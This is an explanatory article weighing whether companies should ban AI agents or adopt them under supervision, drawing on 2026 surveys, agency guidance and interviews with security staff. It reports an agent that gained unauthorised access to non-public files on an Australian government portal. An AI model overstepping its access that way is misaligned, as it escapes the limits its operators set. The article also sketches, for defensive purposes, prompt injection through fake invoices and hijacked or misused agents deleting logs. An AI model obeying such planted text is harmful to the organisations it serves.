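# Should companies avoid AI agents or adopt them under supervision? How security teams weigh unknown risks

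## AI agents, security teams and the two arguments

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or other programs. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can also send emails, change records or start payments. Companies now use agents in customer support, purchasing, programming and other office work. Their security teams have to decide whether to allow this while many of the risks remain unknown. Some teams ban or postpone agents, while others allow them within limits and monitor what they do. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about how employees behave when the security team refuses to allow agents.

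### From chatbot to agent

Most current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, an LLM only returns text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in May 2026 with five counterparts from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the parts that turn an LLM into an agent: external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. The operator sets a goal and the conditions, or triggers, that start the agent's work. The goal can be as loose as minimizing a server's downtime, and the agent works out the steps without a person prompting each one. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a job. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, adds that an agent checks its own results and tries another approach after an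 error. Its steps may also differ between runs, even if it completes the task every time.

Suppose a mid-sized company wants help with its suppliers' invoices. With a chatbot, a clerk pastes in an invoice, asks whether the price looks right and reads the answer. If the answer is wrong, the damage depends on what the clerk does next. If the company uses an agent instead, it gives the agent access to the accounts mailbox, the contract archive and the payment software. When an invoice arrives overnight, the agent reads the email, checks the price and bank details against the contract, prepares a payment and sends it to an employee for approval. The employee approves only the payment, not each email the agent opens or each contract it retrieves.

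Anyone can write to the accounts mailbox, so anyone can put text in front of the assistant. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. A fake invoice might contain a line stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the contract record needs correcting. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that fails in a different way. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off because the logs record these actions as the trusted agent's.

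The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, says in a blog post reprinted by New Business that agents are useful because they work without continuous human intervention, but that this also makes them more hazardous than other AI tools.

### What a security team can forbid, and what it finds out late

The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security. The CISO's team keeps track of computers, programs and accounts, controls who has access to what, watches for intrusions and leads the response to them. This work lets the team block a website on the company network, stop staff from installing a program, or refuse to connect a new product to the mail server. Without that connection, the invoice assistant could not read the mailbox.

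A security team that can veto a connection still has much less power than one that can veto AI. One specialist told CIO Dive that governance covers whether to use a system and who is accountable for it, while security protects systems and data from compromise. According to the consultancy Deloitte, CISOs, chief technology officers, chief information officers and chief data officers already share leadership on AI. According to Okta's *Shadow AI and securing the agentic enterprise* (2026), boards and senior executives are pressing for faster adoption while the security team's duty is still to prevent breaches. Deepen Desai, chief security officer of the security company Zscaler, says in Expert Insights' *AI Was Supposed to Make CISOs' Lives Easier* that "CISOs are not in a place to stop AI."

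Security teams also tend to learn about a tool after people have started using it. This happened before AI too. Decipher's *With AI and Security, 'Everyone is Still Learning'* (2025) recounts that around 2000, when many IT departments were slow to install Wi-Fi, employees bought their own access points and plugged them into the office network. Security specialists call this shadow IT, which the NCSC's *Shadow IT* defines as the unknown assets that people in an organisation use for business purposes. It is rarely malicious, and the NCSC's *Spotlight on shadow IT* attributes it mostly to staff who struggle to complete a task with the approved tools.

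*Shadow AI* likewise means AI tools or agents that people use at work without the security team's knowledge or approval. The NCSC expects it to persist because staff take up new services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The agency cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that the agency also expects falling prices to reinforce the trend.

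Senior people also upload sensitive documents to public AI tools. Madhu Gottumukkala, interim head of the US cyber agency CISA, did this with the public version of ChatGPT while the agency's parent department blocked the tool for other employees. The uploads triggered security features meant to catch leaks, and an internal review followed, according to ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*.

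Other AI arrives in products the company already owns. Vendors switch on AI features, often without telling customers, according to an article on longform.social. In the article, Andrew Walls, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says every CISO he talks to has discovered some shadow AI. Nitin Raina, CISO of the consultancy Thoughtworks, says in another longform.social article that vendors add AI capabilities and that Raina's team cannot always see fully what they do, although it works to find out.

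*Indirect dependence* is an organisation's reliance on AI that it did not decide to adopt and that comes through a supplier, a product or an employee's own tools. It overlaps with shadow AI when, for example, an accounts department relies on the output of a clerk's private chatbot account. *Exposure* is the broader possibility that an AI system harms an organisation, whether or not the organisation uses or relies on AI. A firm that keeps its books on paper is exposed if a fraudster uses an AI model to write a convincing false invoice.

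The dispute is between *refusal*, which means banning, blocking or postponing the use of AI agents, and *supervised use*, which means using agents that the organisation knows about, limits and records. According to DIGIT, the NCSC distinguishes degrees of supervision by what the human does. People may approve actions before they happen (human in the loop), monitor the agent and step in when necessary (human on the loop), or let it run without review (human out of the loop). With the invoice assistant, an employee is in the loop for payments but, unless the company arranges otherwise, out of the loop for everything the assistant reads.

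### The argument for engagement

The case for supervised use starts from the AI that is already present.

1. Organisations already depend on AI that they did not choose.
2. Refusing agents therefore does not remove the risk.
3. An organisation learns the unknown part of the risk only through use.
4. An organisation can keep its use of agents within limits that it controls.

The conclusion is that an organisation should adopt agents under supervision, because avoiding them would leave it facing much of the same risk with less knowledge and less control.

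The opening premise has a stronger and a weaker version. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm, gives the stronger one in *Securing AI agents* (2026), telling companies that they very likely have agents already. The weaker version is only that their suppliers rely on AI. It came up at three meetings of security leaders in May and June 2026, which the Cloud Security Alliance summarises in *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026). Participants discussed exercises in disconnecting an organisation from its AI providers and reconnecting it, and asked what minimum operations would look like if AI systems were unavailable.

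Premise 2 makes two separate claims, that a supplier's AI goes on working whatever the customer decides about agents, and that a ban drives employees' use out of sight. Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), of Google Cloud, make the second claim in *Blocking shadow agents won't work. Here's a more secure way forward*. They report that dozens of security leaders have reacted to consumer-grade agents by trying to block agents entirely. Blocking earlier generative AI often increased shadow AI, they argue, and they presume by analogy that blocking agents will do the same. They wrote in September 2025 that the threat from shadow agents had yet to materialise, and they illustrated it with invented cases. In one, a sales director connects a public email agent to all his accounts. The agent mistakes a client's confidential restructuring plan for a message from a new client and sends out a welcome email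 containing details of the plan.

David Chismon of the NCSC gives a more modest reason, that organisations cannot block connections to every possible AI tool. The subtitle of *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by the risk-management company DNV, goes further and suggests that saying no to generative AI could be the biggest security risk.

In premise 3, an unknown risk is one whose probability or form nobody can yet state. The company in the example may know that its assistant could misread a price, but it may not know what the assistant does when two amendments to a contract contradict each other, because nobody thought to ask. Kaganovich, in Help Net Security's *AI agents are here, now comes the hard part for CISOs*, recommends hands-on experience to help staff understand the particular risks of agents. The six agencies observe that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess the security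 risks fully before deployment. Supporters of engagement can take this observation as a reason to begin small and learn, while a cautious reader can take it as a reason not to deploy.

Without premise 4, the argument would not support using agents. It would show only that the company has a problem, which an agent might make worse. Cisco Talos states the premise most clearly. It says an organisation should apply its existing roles to agents and restrict their access to data accordingly, so that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised user would. This is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Talos accepts that no agent is completely safe, and that simple allow and deny rules may not be enough for software that varies its steps. It still treats the whole matter as threat modelling and risk management, which organisations have practised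 for years.

### The argument for caution

A supporter of refusal can grant that AI is everywhere and ask what an agent adds to it.

1. An agent adds authority to act, which other exposure to AI lacks.
2. Defences and standards for agents are immature.
3. Some of the harm is irreversible.
4. Waiting lets an organisation learn from others cheaply.

The conclusion is that an organisation should refuse agents for now. The premises do not support a permanent refusal, because defences may improve and other people will gain more experience with agents.

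*Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue*, by the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compares turning a model into an agent to giving a brain limbs, and says the danger begins when tools let the model execute commands and modify other systems. In the invoice example, if a supplier uses AI to draft its bills, the company depends on that AI to some extent. But the assistant, unlike the supplier's AI, has a login to the company's payment software.

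The six agencies point to gaps in security tools for agents, immature standards, and rules for human workers that do not always carry over to software. The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorised. It called the advice interim, with formal guidance still in preparation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Security leaders at the Cloud Security Alliance's meetings could not settle whether to treat an agent as an asset, as an extension of the person who created it or as something new. The Alliance says practitioners are improvising while they wait for clearer frameworks.

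Premise 3 concerns reversibility, meaning whether an organisation can undo an action, or a decision to adopt, without unacceptable loss. The approval step in the example stops a wrong payment, but it doesn't stop the assistant from emailing one supplier's confidential prices to another, and the company cannot undo that disclosure. The six agencies describe a case in which the security team itself bears the loss. A malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the necessary permissions, so it deletes the records that investigators would want.

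The last premise is that a company that waits a year loses only what the agent would have saved, while it can learn from other companies' failures and buy better tools. The Cloud Security Alliance comes close to this view when it proposes guidance that draws on the experience of early adopters. But it also warns that organisations run a significant risk if they wait until agents are widespread before setting up an inventory and rules. The premise is therefore most plausible if companies postpone using agents but continue to prepare for them.

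Premise 1 of each argument is compatible with premise 1 of the other. A company can depend on AI it never chose and still face a new danger from an agent that can reach its payments. The two sides disagree over later premises, about whether a ban leaves the company safer on balance, whether it can learn enough from other people's agents, and whether the limits available today will hold.

### Who makes each argument

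Companies that sell agents are prominent among those who favour engagement. Chuvakin and Kaganovich, whose employer sells agents to businesses, recommend approved enterprise agents with safeguards as the remedy for shadow agents. Companies that sell security for agents make much the same argument. *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, which the software company Docker published with Snyk and Keycard, presents CISOs with a choice between taking on risk that no one fully understands and blocking agents while adoption continues out of sight. It then offers a way to have both speed and control. Okta, which sells identity software, reports that 91% of organisations use agents and only 10% have a strategy for managing them, and on the same page it promotes a product for managing them.

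Security vendors have reason to make both arguments, because a customer who adopts agents and worries about them is a better prospect than one who refuses them. Palo Alto Networks warns of agents that take irreversible actions on manipulated inputs. Its *Agentic AI Security* also advertises the returns, including a global bank that halved the time for modernising its old systems.

The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders and found that over 80% were still increasing their budgets into 2027. *The New Security Agenda* (Trent, 2026) summarises a survey of 100 CISOs by the venture investor a16z, in which 87% expected security spending to rise, partly because their own AI deployments give attackers more targets.

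Government agencies supply most of the material for caution, though the six allow agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rather than advising companies to avoid them. The agencies do not sell agents, but their job is to prevent incidents, and they are not judged on the hours that companies lose by waiting. Gartner, which has advised companies to block AI browsers, sells its advice to the executives who must make the decision.

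CISOs appear on both sides, and their incentives conflict. In Splunk's survey of 650 CISOs, *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), 78% were concerned about their own liability for security incidents. A CISO who approved the invoice assistant would have to explain a fraudulent payment, whereas few boards would ask the CISO to explain the time clerks spent checking invoices by hand. But McLain Sterling, another speaker Expert Insights interviewed, expects CISOs who run an "office of no" to lose their jobs quickly.

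## What security leaders fear and what they do about it

Security leaders said in many 2026 surveys that AI agents worry them. The surveys are weaker evidence of how much harm agents have caused or how many companies have refused them, partly because security vendors paid for most of the research. University researchers who interviewed security staff found people adopting AI tools they did not fully trust.

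### Four fears

A security chief who hesitates over the invoice assistant might fear any of four outcomes. The assistant could reveal one supplier's prices to another. An attacker could take control of it through a fake invoice. It could pay the wrong amount without being attacked. Or it could change a contract record for reasons that nobody can reconstruct when an auditor asks.

Data leaks rank high in the surveys, but much of this worry is about people and chatbots rather than agents. In September 2026, O'Reilly, a technology publisher and training company, asked 209 security professionals about their main concerns. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools. Proofpoint, which sells email and data security, found that 78% of CISOs consider generative AI a security risk. *AI adoption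 brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a key concern is losing customer data through public AI platforms. A company that bans agents can still lose data this way. An agent could also find the data and send it out itself, without an employee pasting anything.

Even an assistant that sends nothing can expose data to the wrong colleague. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the units that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. One interviewee, who tests defences by attacking them, had found a misconfigured Copilot assistant that gave access to every employee's salary.

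Fewer people name the hijacked agent as a main concern. Only 11% of O'Reilly's respondents chose prompt injection, which Mike Loukides, the company's vice-president of content strategy, considers low. He cites a study that found hidden text aimed at AI systems in about 1% of résumés. The respondents were naming only their main concerns, so the other 89% may still think prompt injection is harmful. Their top worry about agents was excessive permissions or the lack of an obvious owner, and an agent's permissions determine what a hijacker can do with it. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed interviewees because they wanted to discuss consequences, not attack techniques. The interviewees kept raising it anyway, and one analyst said that no reliable defence exists yet.

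An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved, as appears to have happened in June 2026. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. It apparently reached no personal medical information.

Thurner's interviewees described more mundane errors. One manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft and the model had no information about the company's routine. False alarms like these waste time, but the interviewees were more afraid that a model would classify a real attack as harmless and an analyst would accept its answer. Almost all of them rated this over-reliance the highest of the five risks on the researchers'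 list.

The fourth fear is being unable to retrace or explain what an agent did. Research by Palo Alto Networks found that 40% of organisations struggled to retrace their agents' actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*). Better logs would help, but they might not show why an agent acted as it did. One of Thurner's analysts complained that people used to be able to explain how they got from A to B, and now they just arrive at B. Asking the model for its reasons may not solve this. Two interviewees warned that a model's citations can be unreliable and that its reasoning can look sound even when its answer is wrong.

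Banks feel this more than most because they have to justify their security tools' outputs to auditors. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) surveyed 14 people at banks and consultancies about using AI to analyse threats. Eight said they used it infrequently because of doubts about interpretability and assurance, but ten expected it to become central within five years.

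### What the surveys counted

The most alarming figure comes from Trellix, a security vendor that surveyed 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. CISOs at 95% of the companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident, meaning one that involves a person or program with legitimate access, in the previous 12 months. Pogorelec points out that the 95% covers any linked incident, so it doesn't show how many were serious. It is also unclear whether "linked" means that the agent caused the incident or that an employee misused it, and "other autonomous system" may include automation that doesn't use LLMs.

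Of the 600 companies in the sample, 587 reported at least one insider incident. If 570 companies (95% of the sample) could link an incident to an autonomous system, that is 97% of those that reported any. A large company may have many incidents in a year, and it counts toward the 95% if even one of them is loosely linked to such a system.

In the same survey, AI or autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of incidents at the 587 companies, compared with 43% for careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users and 29% for deliberate abuse by such users. The 28% may not be the share of all incidents. If Trellix averaged the companies' percentages without weighting them by number of incidents, companies with few incidents could have pushed the figure up or down. Suppose one company had 100 incidents, five of them involving agents, and another had a single incident,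 which involved an agent. The average of 5% and 100% is 52.5%, but agents were involved in only six of the 101 incidents, or about 6%.

Small differences in wording matter too. In the Trellix survey, 78% of respondents included AI agents and machine identities (the accounts that programs use) in their definition of insider risk. DTEX, which sells software against insider threats, found that only 19% classified AI agents as equivalent to human insiders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*. Both figures can be right, because a company can regard agents as a source of insider risk without equating them with human insiders.

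*New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI* (Avner, 2026) gives an even higher number, from a December 2025 survey of 250 senior cybersecurity professionals. A market research firm ran the survey for Apono, which sells software for controlling access to sensitive systems. Of those surveyed, 98% said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. Apono's chief executive, Rom Carmel, concluded that CISOs "are pressing the brakes." The 98% combines 77% who reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny with 21% who reported significant delays or reduced scope.

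But a company that adds a review step before the invoice assistant goes live is supervising the agent, not refusing it. Apono also says in its announcement that organisations are not rejecting agents. In January 2026, Okta commissioned a survey of 150 IT and security decision-makers, and 69% said that security concerns were slowing adoption (*Survey*, 2026). That is lower than Apono's figure, perhaps partly because Apono also counted extra reviews and narrower projects.

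All 250 specialists Apono surveyed agreed that attacks on agents' workflows would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks. Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, notes that Apono did not specify what types of attack the respondents had in mind. Such complete agreement probably means the question left them little room to differ.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a later survey, includes the wording of its main questions, which makes the answers easier to judge. In it, 306 security executives rated how far they agreed with three statements: "I know where my agents are", "I know what my agents can connect to" and "I know what my agents can do". Between 45% and 47% were confident on each point, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. These answers measure confidence, which can differ from control. German respondents were the most confident in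 their oversight, yet 58% of them put their companies in the lower two of four maturity levels.

The survey's national figures are also based on few people. Americans made up 14.1% of the sample, or about 43 respondents, so the 12% of them who felt fully aligned with their board and senior executives on AI risk amount to about five people. A more robust result is that 81% of the whole sample were concerned about excessive AI access. Roughly 80% of those who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were were still highly concerned, so keeping an inventory of agents seems to do little to ease concern.

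Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, asked whether security teams use agents in their own defensive work. Palmer (2026) reports in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that 25% did, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering it for the next one to two years and 20% had no plans. One respondent explained that an agent that is "confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." Palmer does not give the number of respondents, and the figures do not show how many companies allow agents in other work, such as customer support.

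Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI. While 86% said AI had helped them detect IT or security problems faster, 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because of the time it took to check the agents' answers. Most respondents run systems and are not responsible for breaches, so they may see more of the benefit than a CISO does.

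Like the vendors who argue for engagement, the surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in the answers. Apono sells the access controls that its survey found lacking. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of respondents were concerned about agents in the workforce, and 96% said that defensive AI, which Darktrace sells, significantly improves their security. This interest does not make the answers false, but it gives sponsors reason to ask broad questions about fear and few about how much money or data anyone lost.

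The surveys do consistently show that most companies respond to the fear by adding conditions. They review projects for longer, narrow them or run pilots. Blocking is more common when security teams discover unapproved AI. In Okta's survey, 35% said they usually block such a tool, and 29% said they bring it under the company's controls.

### What security staff say in interviews

Thurner and colleagues interviewed analysts, engineers, managers, CISOs and people who test defences at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Interviewees drew their ideal workflow with an LLM in it and then had to argue against their own design. The researchers also recorded whether each statement came from experience or expectation, a distinction vendors do not make in their published figures.

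Most interviewees wanted AI to assist with security decisions, not make them. Earlier studies had found that doubts about reliability kept security teams from adopting AI. These interviewees had the same doubts, but many were strongly willing to adopt it anyway. They said competitors were investing and defenders had to keep up with attackers. An engineer whose team was still in the early stages said there was "no turning back now" and called the pressure immense.

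This pressure explains why people adopt, but it isn't evidence that adoption is safe. The researchers worry that it may lead to deployment before adequate safeguards are in place, and some of their findings support that concern. Almost all the interviewees proposed reducing errors through retrieval, in which the model looks up the organisation's own documents before answering, but only one mentioned using it. Almost all thought that running models on their own computers would easily prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their security work.

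They also disagreed about automatic responses to attacks. One analyst considered them too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, and argued that if the software locks an account by mistake, an administrator can unlock it the next day. This argument applies only to actions an administrator can undo. The CISO of an international company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of this work, including the first check when an account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in that time.

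The study has a bias towards adoption. The researchers recruited people who had used LLMs, and volunteers may be keener on LLMs than their colleagues. They also asked participants to draw an ideal workflow on the assumption that it would include an LLM. Most of the conversation was about LLM tools in general, not agents with authority to act. The interviews therefore show how people can be worried about LLMs and still be willing to use them, but not how common this is among security staff.

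In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) describe how two doctoral students spent six months in a multinational company's security operations centre. They worked with staff to build LLM tools for tasks such as writing database queries and tracing the cause of an incident. The 18 participants, including the CISO, began as sceptics and ended as regular users. This gives some support to the claim that organisations learn through use, but the study covers only one company, and the researchers were assessing tools they had helped to build. The staff may also have come to trust the tools for reasons other than safety, such as the time they saved.

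### Blame, liability and the visible ban

Security staff feel competitive pressure to adopt agents but fear being blamed if something goes wrong. Apono found that executives often champion agents while CISOs and their teams remain accountable for the risk. A CISO would therefore have to answer for an agent's fraudulent payment, even if the finance department took credit for the savings from using the agent.

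An example with invented figures shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose the assistant saves $200,000 a year and carries a 2% annual chance of a $3 million loss. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, so the company gains $140,000 a year on average. A CISO who takes the blame for losses and gets little credit for savings might give losses five times the weight of gains. The expected loss then counts as $300,000, and the CISO refuses an agent that would benefit the company on average. But if the chance of the loss is actually 10%, the expected loss is $300,000 and refusal is the right decision. Nobody knows the true chance for a new kind of agent, so an outsider cannot easily tell excessive caution from good judgement. The executive who will get credit for the savings has the opposite bias.

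CISOs report feeling exposed. In the Trellix survey, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown during the year, and 69% worried about their own liability, close to the 78% in Splunk's earlier survey. Proofpoint found that 79% were expected to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. But Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders found that many employers now also judge CISOs on the business value they enable by reducing risk. Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk. The finance department would then share responsibility for a wrong payment involving the invoice assistant.

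Two American cases show how far personal liability has gone. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, after a major cyberattack in 2020. In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the allegations but let narrow fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures go ahead against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, which it cannot bring again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

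Joseph Sullivan, the former chief security officer of Uber, fared worse. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction of justice and misprision (concealing a felony) for trying to cover up the theft, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. McKeown (2025), writing for the federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review it, as MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reports.

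The claims that survived longest against Brown concerned what SolarWinds had disclosed about its security, and Sullivan concealed a breach from a regulator. Neither man faced charges for approving a technology that later failed. A CISO who approves the invoice assistant in good faith and reports its failures honestly has little to fear from these precedents, but could still lose the job. The greater danger is making a false statement about how well the company controls its agents.

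Fear of liability can backfire. During the SolarWinds case, industry leaders worried that it would discourage CISOs from documenting vulnerabilities, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Companies need such records to supervise agents.

Supporters of engagement can add that fear of blame may lead security leaders to choose a ban that does not work, because a ban is easy to show to a board. If a clerk breaks the ban by connecting a private agent to the accounts mailbox, and the agent leaks contracts, the CISO can blame the clerk, but the ban has not protected the company. One CISO told Thurner and colleagues that employees forward data to their private email to enter it into ChatGPT. Karaosman and colleagues likewise found bank staff using public AI tools despite restrictions.

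O'Reilly's survey suggests that the quality of the rules matters. At companies with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% of respondents called the use of unapproved tools widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. The figure for companies with no policy was close to 35%. Companies that write thorough policies may also be better run in other ways, so the policy may not explain the whole difference.

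Supervision can be just as much for show. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that people who have seen a model get things right skip one review, then more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. After a fraudulent payment, a CISO could point to the approval step in the invoice process even if the clerk had clicked without reading anything.

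## AI that reaches an organisation without a decision to adopt it

Supporters of engagement argue that organisations already depend on AI through their suppliers, software and employees' own tools. A company can test this by asking what would stop working if the AI disappeared, since a tool can be present without anyone relying on it. A company that wants some control also needs to know how much of the AI it can see and how much its contracts let it refuse.

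### Features inside software the company already has

Suppose an update to the invoice company's accounting software lets it read each invoice and fill in the supplier, amount and date, which a clerk used to type. Nobody at the company decided to adopt AI. In *Inheriting the Receipts*, Brockway (2026) of the security consultancy TrustedSec writes that vendors turn on such features by default and cover them with a contract amendment that probably nobody read. Brockway offers this as professional experience, without figures. In SC Media's *The rise of shadow AIT*, David Girvin of Sumo Logic says that many organisations think they have removed AI and then find AI-enabled products on every machine. Sumo Logic sells monitoring software and sponsored the discussion.

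The company can see the new button and perhaps a release note, but it may not know whose model processes the invoices, where the text goes or how long anyone keeps it. Its ability to refuse the feature depends mostly on whether the vendor provides an off switch. Subscription terms often let vendors change their features, and a customer without a switch can only complain, bargain at renewal or leave. A large customer has a better chance of getting a switch than a mid-sized one.

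If the company turned the feature off in the first week, the clerk would go back to typing in invoices. A year later, if a clerk had left and the company hadn't replaced them because the software did the typing, turning it off would leave a pile of unpaid invoices. Other AI is important from the start. For example, many email filters use machine learning to catch fraud, and a company that removed its filter would receive more fake invoices.

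Some built-in features also take actions, such as sending reminders or changing records. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 40% of respondents named online software with built-in automation as a place where unknown agents turn up. According to an opinion piece on TechRadar, Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. Bessemer claims that companies very likely have agents already, and an ordinary update can make that true. A company that wants to refuse agents therefore has to check its updates for features that take actions.

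### Suppliers that use AI in their own work

A payroll firm may use AI to check timesheets, and a freight company may use it to plan deliveries. Their customers see the payslips and the parcels, but may never learn that AI was used unless they ask.

The best figures on suppliers come from British regulators, which have no product to sell. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey of AI in the industry as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网财经, 2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's report on the survey. Wraight (2026) also reports the figure, in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, but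 it does not mean that AI runs half of a bank's vital systems.

The 53% also doesn't show growth from the previous edition. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that a third of AI uses came from third parties, but that figure covered all uses, including minor ones.

Banks presumably bought most of these systems on purpose, so the 53% shows reliance on suppliers more than AI adopted unnoticed. It is more worrying that only 24% of firms said they understood the third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about security. The survey used self-reports from about 100 firms, so the 24% would be too high if some overrated their knowledge. Regulators also ask financial firms about their suppliers, so a mid-sized manufacturer may well know less about its own.

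The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a supplier that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. If the customer has given a general authorisation, the supplier must still announce new subcontractors so that the customer can object. A payroll firm that starts sending salaries to an AI provider would usually have to give this notice. The rule doesn't apply if the payroll firm runs the model on its own computers, or if the data isn't personal, such as a list of steel prices. In those cases the customer needs its own clause in the contract, which a supplier with thousands of customers may refuse to write.

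Dependence is strongest here because removing the AI could stop the service. If the payroll firm has no other way to check timesheets, its customers' employees may get paid late. The disconnection exercises that security leaders discussed in May and June 2026 would help a company identify such services. Changing suppliers may not help much, since competitors often rent the same technology. In the British survey, three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A faulty update at one supplier could therefore disrupt several banks at once.

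### Employees' own tools and agents

Surveys of unapproved tools produce the largest numbers in this debate, and the most quoted comes from ThreatDown, the business brand of the security company Malwarebytes. Its report, *74% of organizations exposed to shadow AI*, found that 74% of organisations were running more AI tools than they expected. Most had predicted five or fewer, and 30% found 16 or more. They had also assumed that about 33% of their staff used AI, but the median was 58%.

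ThreatDown did this research shortly before it launched a product that detects AI tools, and it uses the results to promote the product. It doesn't say how many companies it studied or how it counted. A company that expected five tools and found six would count towards the 74%. Somebody may also have approved an unexpected tool, since large companies lose track of what they have bought.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey, reported in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), is better documented and concerns agents. It collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the survey, 82% of respondents reported discovering a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The press release states that 82% of enterprises "have"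 unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown to the security team once the team has discovered it. The count also includes workflows, so some of the discoveries may have been fairly simple automation.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, and 82% had found an agent they had not known about, so at least half must have been in both groups. The Alliance treats this as a contradiction. It could be one, but a team that searches well will find more agents than a team that never looks, and may then have good reason to feel confident.

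BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI*, SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Shadow AI* report results from three more vendors, which the table lists alongside the two larger figures.

| Who paid | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | Detection of AI tools | Not stated | 74% of organisations ran more AI tools than expected |
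| Token Security | Security for agents | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% discovered an unknown agent or workflow within a year |
| Cato Networks | Network security | 600 IT leaders | 61% found unauthorised AI tools |
| Pathlock | Control of identities and access | 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers | 51% were not confident that they knew all their agents |
| 1Password | Password management | 5,000 workers | 27% had used unauthorised AI tools |

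A sixth vendor, MIND, found that nearly a third of organisations know they have unknown agents, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Agents*. That is far below the 82% that had found an agent at some point in the past year, but MIND's figure covers only organisations that know of a problem now.

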